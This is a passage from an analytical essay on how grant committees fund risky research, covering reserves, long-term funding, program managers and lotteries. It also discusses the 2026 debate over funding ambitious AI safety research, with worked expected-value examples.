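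Evidence from outside AI safety is mixed. In experiments by Carson and colleagues, scientists tended to drop divisive projects when money ran short and did not favor them when it grew. The drug companies that Krieger and colleagues studied used extra money to develop more novel drugs, but unlike grant committees, they could keep the profits from a success.

Caution can also have causes that more money would not remove. Explaining why the Long-Term Future Fund closed, Parikh wrote that some of the grants its managers found most exciting were legally awkward for the charity that housed it. These included grants to individuals, companies and work close to politics. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh increasingly chose what to consider by what the charity could easily handle. A small committee inside a larger institution may become more cautious in this way without deciding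 to.

The size of a budget also matters less than how it compares with the supply of good proposals. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications as an SFF evaluator in 2021, then finding plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. By 2026, Mowshowitz would gladly have directed far more money than the round had, even though SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year.

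Lightspeed Grants had faced a similar shortage in 2023. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of requests that would have met the standards of earlier rounds, and expected the program to fund $5 million to $10 million of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later reported that Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million.

### AI safety money in 2026

When the LTFF began in 2017, few others funded AI safety work. By the time it closed in August 2026, several grantmakers had set up large programs for technical research, policy and career changes, and a shortage of money was no longer the only concern. Parikh and the other managers also thought they could do more good in other jobs, including Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. They planned to distribute much of the LTFF's remaining money through that platform's first round.

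Under this arrangement, some people had several roles in the same grant. Habryka had managed the LTFF, ran the platform and was one of its evaluators. The fee waiver was meant to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, but a commenter on the closure announcement pointed out that the larger conflict was in deciding who got the money. In a field this small, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

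Much more money may become available. Mowshowitz expects many new donors as people sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times what the LTFF has granted in total. The estimate covers giving to every cause, though, and people often take years to give away money they have promised.

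If a fund expects donors to have much more money later, it should spend more now, because a dollar will have to go to weaker projects by then. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion partly for this reason. EA Funds argues for a similar increase in AI safety funding, on the grounds that organizations must exist before they can use large donations.

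EA Funds argues that organizations are now scarcer than money, and it launched the Transformative AI Fund to help create them. The fund started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds also argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. The starting money would pay for about seven grants of $150,000 or forty of $25,000. If every grant had a 5% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of no hits would be 70% with seven grants and 13% with forty. Small grants probably have lower odds, but they could be slightly less than a fifth as likely to succeed and still give the fund about the same chance of a hit.

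Parikh doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice and act on important ideas that others have overlooked. Mowshowitz fears that new donors will give to safe, easily explained projects or to conservative institutions that all make the same mistakes. Habryka believes that philanthropic foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators. These opinions are informed, but Mowshowitz and Habryka both work on a platform that sells evaluators' judgment, and EA Funds called organizations scarce while it was raising money to start them.

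A grant program can also run short of both money and the capacity to evaluate proposals. In 2025, ACX Grants turned away some good ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth and others because it had run out of money, according to Astral Codex Ten. Extra donations would have helped only the second group.

A much larger budget would also lower the bar, making proposals with a smaller chance of success worth funding. An ambitious proposal with a payoff of 60 units needs a 2.7% chance of success to meet a bar of 1.6. If the bar fell to 0.29, as it did with the largest budget in the example of the two curves, a 0.5% chance would be enough. The committee would then have to distinguish a proposal with a 0.5% chance from one with no chance, which is even harder than distinguishing 2.5% from 5%.

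## Arrangements that protect risky research

A bigger budget lets a committee fund more ambitious projects, but members may still spend the extra money on safe ones. Some funders therefore set money aside for risky work, fund researchers for longer, put one person in charge, or award some grants by lottery.

### Money set aside for risky work

Ambitious proposals tend to lose when reviewers compare them with safe ones, so some agencies give them a separate competition. The NIH's High-Risk, High-Reward Research program offers several kinds of award, including the Pioneer Award for scientists with bold plans and the Transformative Research Award, which dates from 2009, for single projects. Neither award requires the early results that reviewers of ordinary grants usually expect.

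NIH (2021) evaluated whether the Transformative Research Awards had produced a paradigm shift in biomedical research. Surveys of award holders and senior scientists showed no significant difference in transformative potential between work funded by these awards and work by Pioneer Award holders. The samples were small enough to hide a real difference, and the agency warned against treating the results as firm. Both awards use reserved money, so comparing them cannot show whether reserving money helps.

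From 1990 to 2006, the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research let program officers fund up to two years of work without outside review. Applicants wrote a few pages, usually after talking to the officer. The NSF made 4,972 of these grants for a total of $284 million, or about $57,000 each, which is not far from the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, surveyed grant recipients, interviewed program officers and traced citations to the funded work. They had expected about 10% of projects to have significant results and 1% to have spectacular ones, but judged that more than 10% were spectacular, meaning they helped create new fields of research. One grant in the 1990s supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, a sequencing method that no refereed article had yet suggested.

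The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had suggested that about 3% of projects should be transformative. Wagner and Alexander concluded that the officers had been too cautious, since a program that takes real risks should have more failures. But their count relied partly on what recipients and officers said about their own projects, and they had no control group. The grants clearly started some important work, but other funders can't rely on a 10% hit rate.

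Two-thirds of the recipients who answered the survey had used their results for a full proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, about three times the NSF's usual rate. The early results probably helped, although officers may also have picked researchers who would have done well anyway.

NSF program officers could spend up to 5% of the agency's money on exploratory grants, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency did not reward staff for taking risks. According to FAS, the two programs that replaced these grants, one of them for urgent research, received roughly 2% of NSF grant money in 2013. The NSF says it has no budget target for transformative research, so its exploratory grants have had a spending cap but no minimum.

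### Why applicants play safe

Reserved money achieves little if researchers don't propose risky work. A quarter of the recipients whom Wagner and Alexander surveyed had sought an exploratory grant largely because they thought a review panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or far from accepted theory. The biologist Gene Robinson suspected that gene activity in the brain shaped honeybee behavior, but he did not try for a full grant because funders considered the honeybee unsuitable for genomic research. An exploratory grant paid for his first experiments, which became one of the foundations of a new field, sociogenomics.

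Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that researchers would avoid risk even if reviewers welcomed it. Outsiders see only what a researcher publishes, so when a project fails, they cannot tell whether the researcher tried something difficult or did not work hard. Scientists who want their colleagues to work hard must therefore reward results, which penalizes anyone whose risky project fails.

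In their model, each researcher chooses how hard to work, *e*, and how much risk to take, *r*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is *e* × (1 − *r*), and a publishable result is worth *r* on average. This gives:

**expected scientific value = e × (1 − r) × r**

If researchers work at full effort, the value peaks at 0.25, when *r* is 0.5. But researchers in the model dislike gambling with their livelihoods, and they set the rewards collectively. The rewards they choose lead them to take less risk and work less hard, which lowers the value to about 0.20. Someone who cared only about scientific progress could get 0.25 by rewarding great discoveries much more richly, but researchers would be worse off. If everyone could see how hard each researcher worked, progress and researchers' welfare would not conflict, because the community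 could pay all hard-working researchers the same whatever they found.

The running example shows how far an applicant's interests can differ from a committee's. Suppose a researcher's career reward is proportional to the value of the result, and satisfaction grows with the square root of the reward, as Gross and Bergstrom assume. The researcher's expected satisfaction is then 0.80 × √2, or about 1.1, from the safe project and 0.05 × √60, or about 0.4, from the ambitious one, so the researcher would choose the safe project.

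The model assumes that all researchers are alike and that each has only one project, whereas real scientists can combine a risky project with safer work. Gross and Bergstrom also proved their result only for when effort affects the chance of a publishable result but not its value. In a second numerical example, where effort affects both, researchers still took too little risk.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) finds that researchers in biomedicine and chemistry pass up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, though they take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations. Unusual strategies are more common in the most cited papers and in papers by prizewinners than in other papers. This comparison shows what successful risk-taking looks like, but not how many unusual projects failed.

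Safe science can spread even if researchers don't consciously choose to be cautious. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates labs that prosper when they earn credit and pass on their habits. Labs that take risks earn credit less often, so cautious habits can take over unless risky successes bring large enough rewards.

Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, in *Funding Risky Research* (2022), describe the same caution among applicants, reviewers and funding agencies. They suggest remedies such as judging proposals as a group instead of one at a time, and relying less on early results and recent publication counts. A funder that changes only its review panel may still receive proposals that are as safe as before.

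### Paying people for longer

Another remedy is to fund a researcher for several years and let them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, does this for biomedical scientists. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years, typically renewed their appointments at least once, and phased out its support if it decided to stop. An ordinary NIH grant paid for a defined project, usually for three to five years, and renewal depended heavily on results.

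In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability that HHMI would appoint someone with that record, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled its appointees. They compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, which removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having always published more.

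| Measure | HHMI investigators compared with similar NIH-funded scientists |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Flops: papers cited less than the scientist's least cited earlier work, adjusted for age | 35% more |

The HHMI investigators had more hits and more flops than the other scientists, as one would expect of people taking more risk. But they also published 39% more papers, so the share of their papers that flopped was about the same as the other scientists', while the share that were hits was about 40% larger. Changes in the subjects of their papers also suggested that they were exploring new lines of research.

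The weighting can account only for differences that appear in a scientist's record. HHMI may have noticed promise that the record did not reveal, or chosen people whose best work was already under way. Its investigators also received more money, prestige and expert feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from longer support and tolerance of failure.

### One accountable program manager

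When a panel decides, no single person is responsible for what it rejects. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) relies instead on program managers, whom it hires for a few years, often from universities and industry. A manager chooses a problem, persuades the agency's leaders to back a program, recommends which teams to fund and can drop those that fall behind. Reviewers advise the manager, who does not need them to agree.

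Britain created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on similar lines. It began work in 2023 with £800 million, and each program director designs and runs a set of projects in one area.

The evidence for this arrangement is mostly DARPA's successes, such as the computer network that grew into the internet. As with Karnofsky's philanthropic hits, a list of successes does not show how many programs failed. ARIA is too new to have a track record, and the evidence from ARPA-E, which works in a similar way, covers only short-term performance.

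The NSF also let a single officer decide on its exploratory grants. Wagner and Alexander found that the most fruitful projects came out of repeated discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable officer. Officers often had to recognize an idea's potential themselves, because researchers did not always see how important it could become. Officers funded 76% of the exploratory proposals they received in 2005, partly because they had already talked applicants out of writing unsuitable ones.

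NSF program officers spent only a fraction of what they were allowed to spend on exploratory grants. They also managed ordinary grants, so they could do their jobs without using the exploratory ones. A DARPA manager's job, by contrast, is to run an ambitious program, with only a few years to do it. Giving one person the power to take risks therefore seems to work best when taking risks is that person's main task.

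### Drawing lots

Reviewers can hardly rank the strong proposals, so Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed in *Research Funding* that committees use review only to find the best ones, then choose the winners from those by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council had started using such partial lotteries in 2013.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has one of the most carefully designed versions. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set it out in five steps:

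1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model corrects for strict and generous scorers and estimates how uncertain each proposal's quality is.
3. The model gives each proposal an expected rank, which is 1 plus the chance that each rival is better. A proposal with three rivals whose chances of being better are 10%, 40% and 70% has an expected rank of 2.2.
4. The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
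5. The funder pays for proposals that are clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it and draws lots among the rest. A proposal counts as "clearly" above or below if the range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank does not touch the line.

Heyard and colleagues tried this method on the scores from a 2020 fellowship round. In medicine, with 14 proposals and money for seven, it would have funded five, rejected five and drawn two winners from the remaining four. Only one of the other four panels would have needed a draw, also for two places among four proposals. Across all five panels, lots would have decided four of 32 grants. The SNSF chose the 50% range to keep draws small, because lotteries are controversial and a wider range would leave more to chance.

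Some funders use lotteries to choose among good applications. The British Academy enters every application that passes a quality threshold. In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation shortlisted 119 of 594 applications, and its jury of eight approved 17 directly and entered 85 in a lottery. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* describes an Austrian program that selects twelve projects by review and draws twelve more by lot from the remaining high-quality applications.

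A lottery helps a funder that wants to limit the worst outcome but cannot put a probability on every possibility. If the funder can assign those probabilities, choosing without a lottery is always at least as good on average, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and nobody can say which is better. If the committee simply picks one, the better proposal may have no chance, whereas a coin toss gives it a 50% chance whichever it is.

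Whether a draw helps ambitious proposals also depends on how the funder chooses which proposals enter it. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a funder could treat any score between a proposal's lowest and highest as plausible. With a bar of 2.5, a proposal scored 5, 1, 1 and 1 would then enter the draw alongside one scored 3, 3, 3 and 2, instead of losing on its average. The version of the Swiss model that Heyard and colleagues recommend assumes that scores are equally noisy for every proposal, so it gives no such help to proposals that divide the panel.

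Lotteries can also move the arbitrary decision from who gets funded to who enters the draw. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) give an example in which two proposals have an equal chance of the last grant. One reviewer then raises a third proposal's score by a point, which puts it in the draw and increases its chance from zero to one in three. On real scores from the SNSF and two machine learning conferences, changing one review by a point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. In one of their examples, four candidates for two grants have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

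### What lotteries have changed

The best evidence so far concerns who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports on three years of small grants in the humanities and social sciences. The number of applicants rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and around 60% passed the threshold. The share of grants held by researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

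Most of that increase came from a rise in the group's share of applications, from 13% to 19%. Before the change, its share of grants was 85% of its share of applications, and afterward it was 89%. The draw therefore seems to have mattered less than its effect on who chose to apply. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase could have had other causes. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

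The Volkswagen Foundation had outside evaluators interview grantees and compare its approvals before and after it introduced a lottery. They concluded that lotteries particularly suit programs for groundbreaking research and can increase diversity and reduce the risk of bias. These conclusions concern the selection process and do not show that the grants led to bolder or better results.

Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education put the draw before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, describe its 2024 round, which had €50 million to give:

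- Applicants sent in 6,033 outlines of no more than 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible.
- The foundation drew 500 and invited full proposals.
- Reviewers read the 461 proposals that arrived and chose 152.

Luebber and colleagues estimate that applicants, reviewers and staff spent time worth €4.2 million, 68% less than the €13.1 million it would have been if everyone who said they would write a full proposal had done so. A full proposal took an applicant about 39 hours and collaborators another 33. Women received about 47% of grants, compared with 38% in 2022, when the foundation took applications first come, first served. That rule may have put women off, so the comparison does not show how a lottery differs from ordinary review. Applicants were evenly split between the lottery and a conventional competition.

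The drawback was that the foundation never considered 91% of the eligible ideas beyond an outline. This matters less for a funder that wants many decent projects than for one looking for a few major successes. It also discards reviewers' most reliable judgment, which is telling weak proposals from strong ones.

### What five people with $1 million could copy

A reserve is the easiest arrangement for a small committee to adopt. In the running example, the fund could set aside $300,000 for three ambitious grants and spend the rest on seven safe ones. The expected value would be 20.2 units, compared with 16 for ten safe grants and 30 for ten ambitious ones. A committee that fully trusted its 5% estimate would therefore spend more than $300,000 on ambitious grants. A reserve is useful when a committee suspects that its members score ambitious work too low but is not sure enough to spend the whole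 budget on it.

The NSF's experience suggests that the $300,000 should be a minimum that members have to spend. But a fixed minimum can force them to fund bad proposals. An ambitious proposal with a 1% chance of success is worth 0.6 units, much less than a safe one. When nothing better is available, the committee could carry the money over to next year's reserve. If the money went to safe projects instead, members who preferred them would have a reason to judge every ambitious proposal too weak to fund.

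One member could run the reserve for two or three years, talk to researchers before they apply and be accountable for the results. The other four members would check proposals for possible harm but could not reject one merely because it was likely to fail. This differs from a golden ticket or regranting because one person is responsible for finding ambitious work. A part-time member could probably manage three such grants a year, though not with the attention a DARPA manager gives a program.

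A small committee cannot match HHMI's support, which now comes to about $11 million per investigator over seven years. Even extending grants from one year to two halves the number the fund can make, so it is worthwhile only if the extra year more than doubles a project's chance of success. The committee could copy HHMI's gradual exit by promising $25,000, about three months' support, to anyone whose ambitious project fails after an honest attempt. Eight grants of $100,000 and eight such payments would cost $1 million.

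The fund would then make eight ambitious grants instead of ten, and the expected value would drop from 30 units to 24. The promise would make up for this loss if it attracted proposals with an average chance of success of 6.25% instead of 5%. That seems possible if good researchers are holding back their riskiest ideas, though no funder has measured the effect of such a payment.

A small committee also has an advantage over the scientific community in Gross and Bergstrom's model, because it can see how hard researchers work. A monthly call and a shared research log would let members see whether a grantee had made a serious attempt, and they could renew support on that basis even if the work had produced nothing publishable. Gross and Bergstrom note that funders with special programs for risky research still ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, which encourages researchers to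 play safe.

Drawing lots would help such a committee least. If five members whose time is worth $100 an hour spend another hour deciding between two close proposals, the discussion costs $500. That is 0.5% of a $100,000 grant but 20% of a $2,500 one, so a draw makes more sense for very small grants. Drawing before review would save little, because an application that takes less than an hour to write wastes little time. If the British Academy's experience is a guide, announcing a lottery could also attract many more applications, and at three hours each, the committee would spend far more time reading them than the draw saved.

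## The dispute over ambitious research in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and people who know the field well disagree about whether its funders are too cautious. A public argument began in May, when Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious research. A grantmaker, the head of a safety lab and several researchers replied on the forum LessWrong. They mostly agreed on the facts but drew different conclusions about what deserves more support.

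### Ambitious and incremental safety work

Incremental work in AI safety improves the tests and training methods that AI developers already use. A researcher might write a harder test for deception, or adjust a model's training so that it lies less often. A researcher can finish such a project in months and can usually tell whether it worked.

Ambitious research aims to find methods that would still work for systems far more capable than today's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that current methods may not. Some ambitious researchers build mathematical theories of alignment, or getting an AI system to do what people intend. They hope to prove how a system will behave instead of testing it case by case. Others work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained neural network into parts people can understand. The most ambitious version of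 this work aims to understand a whole network well enough to see whether it has goals its developers did not intend.

A single subfield can contain both incremental and ambitious work. Braun, who works on interpretability, considers it incremental to apply an existing interpretability tool to a new problem or to make the tool slightly better. Adam Shai, another researcher in the discussion, thought some of the work people call "ambitious" interpretability was not very ambitious. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the terms mean.

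### Braun's complaint and the replies

Braun had meant mainly to thank people whose ambitious safety research had not worked out, or not yet. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety lab Redwood Research, agreed that jobs discourage ambition, because many are at AI companies that push people toward currently important problems. But Shlegeris did not think funding had the same bias, and could not name an ambitious line of research that needed more encouragement.

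Shlegeris was glad that the Alignment Research Center, which works on theory, had tried its approach. But he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse, and wished people had described their progress more carefully.

Braun replied that the two probably disagreed about expected value, and that the gap between ambitious and incremental work was larger than Shlegeris believed. Braun's list of good bets included some interpretability, theories of how neural networks learn, agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals), and Steven Byrnes's work on AI that resembles the human brain. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes already had funding. Braun agreed, but guessed that Byrnes could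 earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company.

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, then cited about $40 million in grants from the past year that came quickly to mind. They all went to one kind of ambitious work, technical research that uses mathematics to seek stronger assurances of safety, done by people who want to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and know the LessWrong literature well. That was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends. Nadeau said that the figure did not settle the question and that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on ambitious research.

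The $40 million total is large, but it doesn't show whether a funder is biased against ambitious research. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so $40 million is about a ninth of a year's spending at that rate. That amount would be generous if the organization had received $45 million of ambitious proposals worth funding, but timid if it had received $400 million. A funder is biased against ambition if the best ambitious proposal it rejects would do more good per dollar than the weakest incremental one it accepts, and nobody in the discussion had figures on rejected proposals.

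Several participants also had a stake in the dispute. Braun works in one of the areas that Shlegeris criticized, and Nadeau's employer made the grants that Nadeau described. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Oliver Habryka, who called the field's funding incentives badly broken, runs Lightcone Commons, which offers donors another way to give.

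Braun later said that the post was not an attack on grantmakers. Ambitious projects often lack short-term milestones, and the people proposing them often lack a track record that outsiders can judge, so such projects would be hard to fund in any field. If that is the cause, a funder could seem biased against ambitious work without disliking it. The correction for rough estimates described earlier lowers the rank of any proposal that is hard to evaluate.

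### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Less than two months after the discussion began, Coefficient Giving funded ambitious research on a much larger scale. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported on July 10 that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before and led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety.

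According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant guarantees $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory, alongside small and medium-sized experiments. It argues that AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check an answer than researchers trying to raise a test score, since a proof, for example, either holds or doesn't. It also counts finding out why alignment is hard as a useful result, so the work could have some value even if its main plan fails.

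The $52 million does not depend on early research results, unlike payments that follow a successful pilot. Resolution could hire well and need many computers even if its theory is making no progress. Coefficient Giving is therefore less protected against funding a failing idea than the word "conditional" suggests. Research results will matter more in the next round, since Resolution plans to seek larger sums from several funders once it has shown some success.

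The grant is strong evidence that the largest funder in the field does not avoid ambitious theory. It is much weaker evidence about how funders treat the applicants Braun had in mind, who often have no track record. Irving did not need to persuade a stranger with a three-page application. Some of the money may still reach less established people, because the guaranteed part includes a small budget for grants to researchers outside Resolution.

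One large grant also saves staff time. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 11 hours per grant, splitting $160 million into 1,600 grants of $100,000 would keep one full-time person busy for almost nine years. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is what most limits its impact. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Grantmakers with that much to give have little reason to spend a day on an unusual $100,000 proposal, so small committees may face the least competition for such proposals.

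### The chance of success and who can judge it

Several people in the discussion thought that ambition can lower a project's chance of success. Richard Ngo argued that researchers who try to be more ambitious often rule out interesting directions that they do not yet know how to scale up. Shai thought that ambitious researchers tend to have less experience, and found it reasonable that they face a higher bar for funding. Jacob Pfau said that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and should not be much more ambitious, but Pfau would probably have agreed with Braun about the more experienced people who do most of the work.

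A newcomer and a veteran could therefore submit the same plan and fall on different sides of the running example's break-even rate.

A commenter called yams doubted that funders can tell such cases apart. Yams argued that only a few dozen people can evaluate ambitious proposals seriously, and that they tend to have strong opinions and to be more excited about their own projects. The 10 to 20 people yams would choose as evaluators are the same people yams would like to see doing everything else. Yams was about 80% confident and had never been present for a decision on this kind of project.

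Braun, by contrast, had the impression that leading researchers, at least in interpretability, receive far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle. If that is right, a small committee can get a much better estimate by emailing one of them and paying a consulting fee. The committee can find out by asking, so this is one of the easier disagreements to resolve. It should ask more than one person, though, since a leading researcher who favors a rival approach may score the proposal too low.

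Training more evaluators is a slower option. Yams thought MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, had mixed results in teaching research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. Andrii Vasylenko blamed poor feedback, because nobody could measure whether trainees' taste had improved. Grant committees have the same difficulty measuring taste.

### How a deadline changes the choice

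An ambitious theory may take many years to develop, and some funders think the field doesn't have that long. Coefficient Giving and Resolution both say that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within the next few years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects this within two years might feel there is no time even to write papers.

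If the ambitious proposal in the running example has an even chance of finishing before such systems arrive, and its result is worthless afterward, its chance of success falls from 5% to 2.5% and its expected value from 3.0 units to 1.5. The safe proposal is still worth 1.6 if it finishes soon enough to be unaffected, which makes it the slightly better choice. The ambitious proposal needs at least about a 53% chance of finishing in time to be the better choice. Two members who agree about everything else should therefore vote differently if one puts that chance at 60% and the other at 45%.

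Most deadlines would also affect the safe project a little. Suppose that the chance of powerful AI arriving is the same every year, that the safe project takes one year and that the ambitious one takes five. Then:

**expected value with a deadline = original expected value × (1 − yearly chance of arrival)^years needed**

| Yearly chance of arrival | Even odds of arrival within | Safe project, 1 year | Ambitious project, 5 years | Ambitious project, cut to 2 years |
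|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 1.52 | 2.32 | 2.71 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.44 | 1.77 | 2.43 |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 1.36 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

The better choice changes at a yearly chance of about 14.5%, which gives even odds of arrival within roughly four and a half years. The last column supports Resolution's case for acting now. If AI systems can cut five years of theory to two, the ambitious project is better in every row, because the deadline was its main problem. The safe project gains little from the same speed-up, since it would probably have finished in time anyway. An applicant who makes this argument should be able to show how much AI already speeds up the work.

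Short timelines can also reduce the value of incremental work. If there is a 50% chance that the safe project's method will fail on the systems that matter most, its expected value drops from 1.6 to 0.8. The ambitious project would then be the better choice even if its chance of success were halved. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* goes further. Its author, a grantmaker, considers a catastrophe almost certain if AI far more capable than people is built without being aligned, and funds technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to such systems. To someone with that view, a better test for today's models may be worth very little.

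A committee does not have to agree on when powerful AI will arrive, since only the average of its members' probabilities matters. If half the members give the ambitious project a 90% chance of finishing in time and the other half give it 20%, the average is 55%. The project is then worth 1.65 units, slightly more than the safe one. A larger funder can instead divide the work among teams. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for powerful AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates.

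### When failure also costs researchers' time

The example has so far treated a failed grant as a loss of $100,000. Shlegeris's objection to interpretability concerned researchers' time, since someone who spends three years on a failed approach cannot spend them on something else. A committee that ignores this will overvalue grants to people who would have done good work without its money.

Without a grant, a researcher already in the field might take a job doing incremental work worth 1.6 units. Funding that person's ambitious project, worth 3.0 units, replaces this work and so adds only 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 units, ignoring whatever the employer does with the salary it saves. If the researcher would otherwise have left the field, the grant adds the full 3.0 units.

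| Grant | Value added with no deadline | Value added if a deadline halves the ambitious project's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project, by someone who would otherwise leave the field | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ambitious project, by someone who would otherwise do safe work | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Safe project, by someone who would otherwise leave the field | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the worst case, the grant slightly sets the field back, even though the researcher is competent and the idea is sound. Shlegeris and Braun could therefore agree on a project's chance of success and still disagree about funding it, if they assumed different things about what the researcher would do instead.

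Some evidence suggests that ambitious grants often bring new people into AI safety. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, credits a colleague with funding dozens of theory and interpretability projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked in the field. The author was arguing for hiring more grantmakers, and it is hard to verify what people would have done without a grant. Coefficient Giving also gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If mathematicians who would otherwise have stayed in number theory fail, their projects have not taken researchers away from other safety work.

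A committee can ask applicants what they would do without the grant. Applicants can guess which answer helps them, so their answers will not be wholly reliable, but a current job offer or a list of recent projects is easy to check. A well-qualified outsider with a strange idea may be a better bet than an experienced safety researcher with the same idea, as long as the outsider's chance of success is not too much lower.

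### What grantmakers do not know

Austin Chen, who runs the charitable funding platform Manifund, wrote the list *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for a strategy summit in October and collected comments on it from about five people with relevant knowledge. The list begins with the chance of a crash in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another thought grantmakers could use AI to forecast it, arguing that AI systems are now better forecasters than people.

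Much of the money for AI safety depends on the success of AI. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortunes support the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, are heavily exposed to AI. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of the AI companies are too. Money that looks plentiful in 2026 could run out before a five-year project finishes.

One respondent wondered whether losing the money in a crash would matter, since safety funding might be worth much less afterward. Another thought a crash probably meant that AI systems were further from being able to build their own successors. Slow research projects would then have time to succeed, which is a reason to worry more about losing their funding.

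In the running example, the ambitious project has an even chance of finishing in time. Suppose that a crash has a 10% chance and happens only in futures where AI progress is slow enough for the project to finish. If the fund pays for everything at the start, the project is worth 1.5 units. If it pays year by year and a crash would end the payments, the project can finish in only 40% of futures, and its value falls by 20% to 1.2 units.

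That result holds only if a crash slows AI progress, and it might not. Chen mentions that a government could shut down Anthropic in favor of a competitor. Donors could then lose their money while AI progress continued at nearly the same speed, and paying in advance would protect a project that might not finish anyway.

A committee that pays the whole grant at the start also can't stop funding a project that is failing. It could instead promise several years of support, review the work each year, and hold the unpaid money in cash or government bonds. The fund would have less to spend on new grants in the meantime, but a fall in the value of AI companies would not reduce the money it had set aside.
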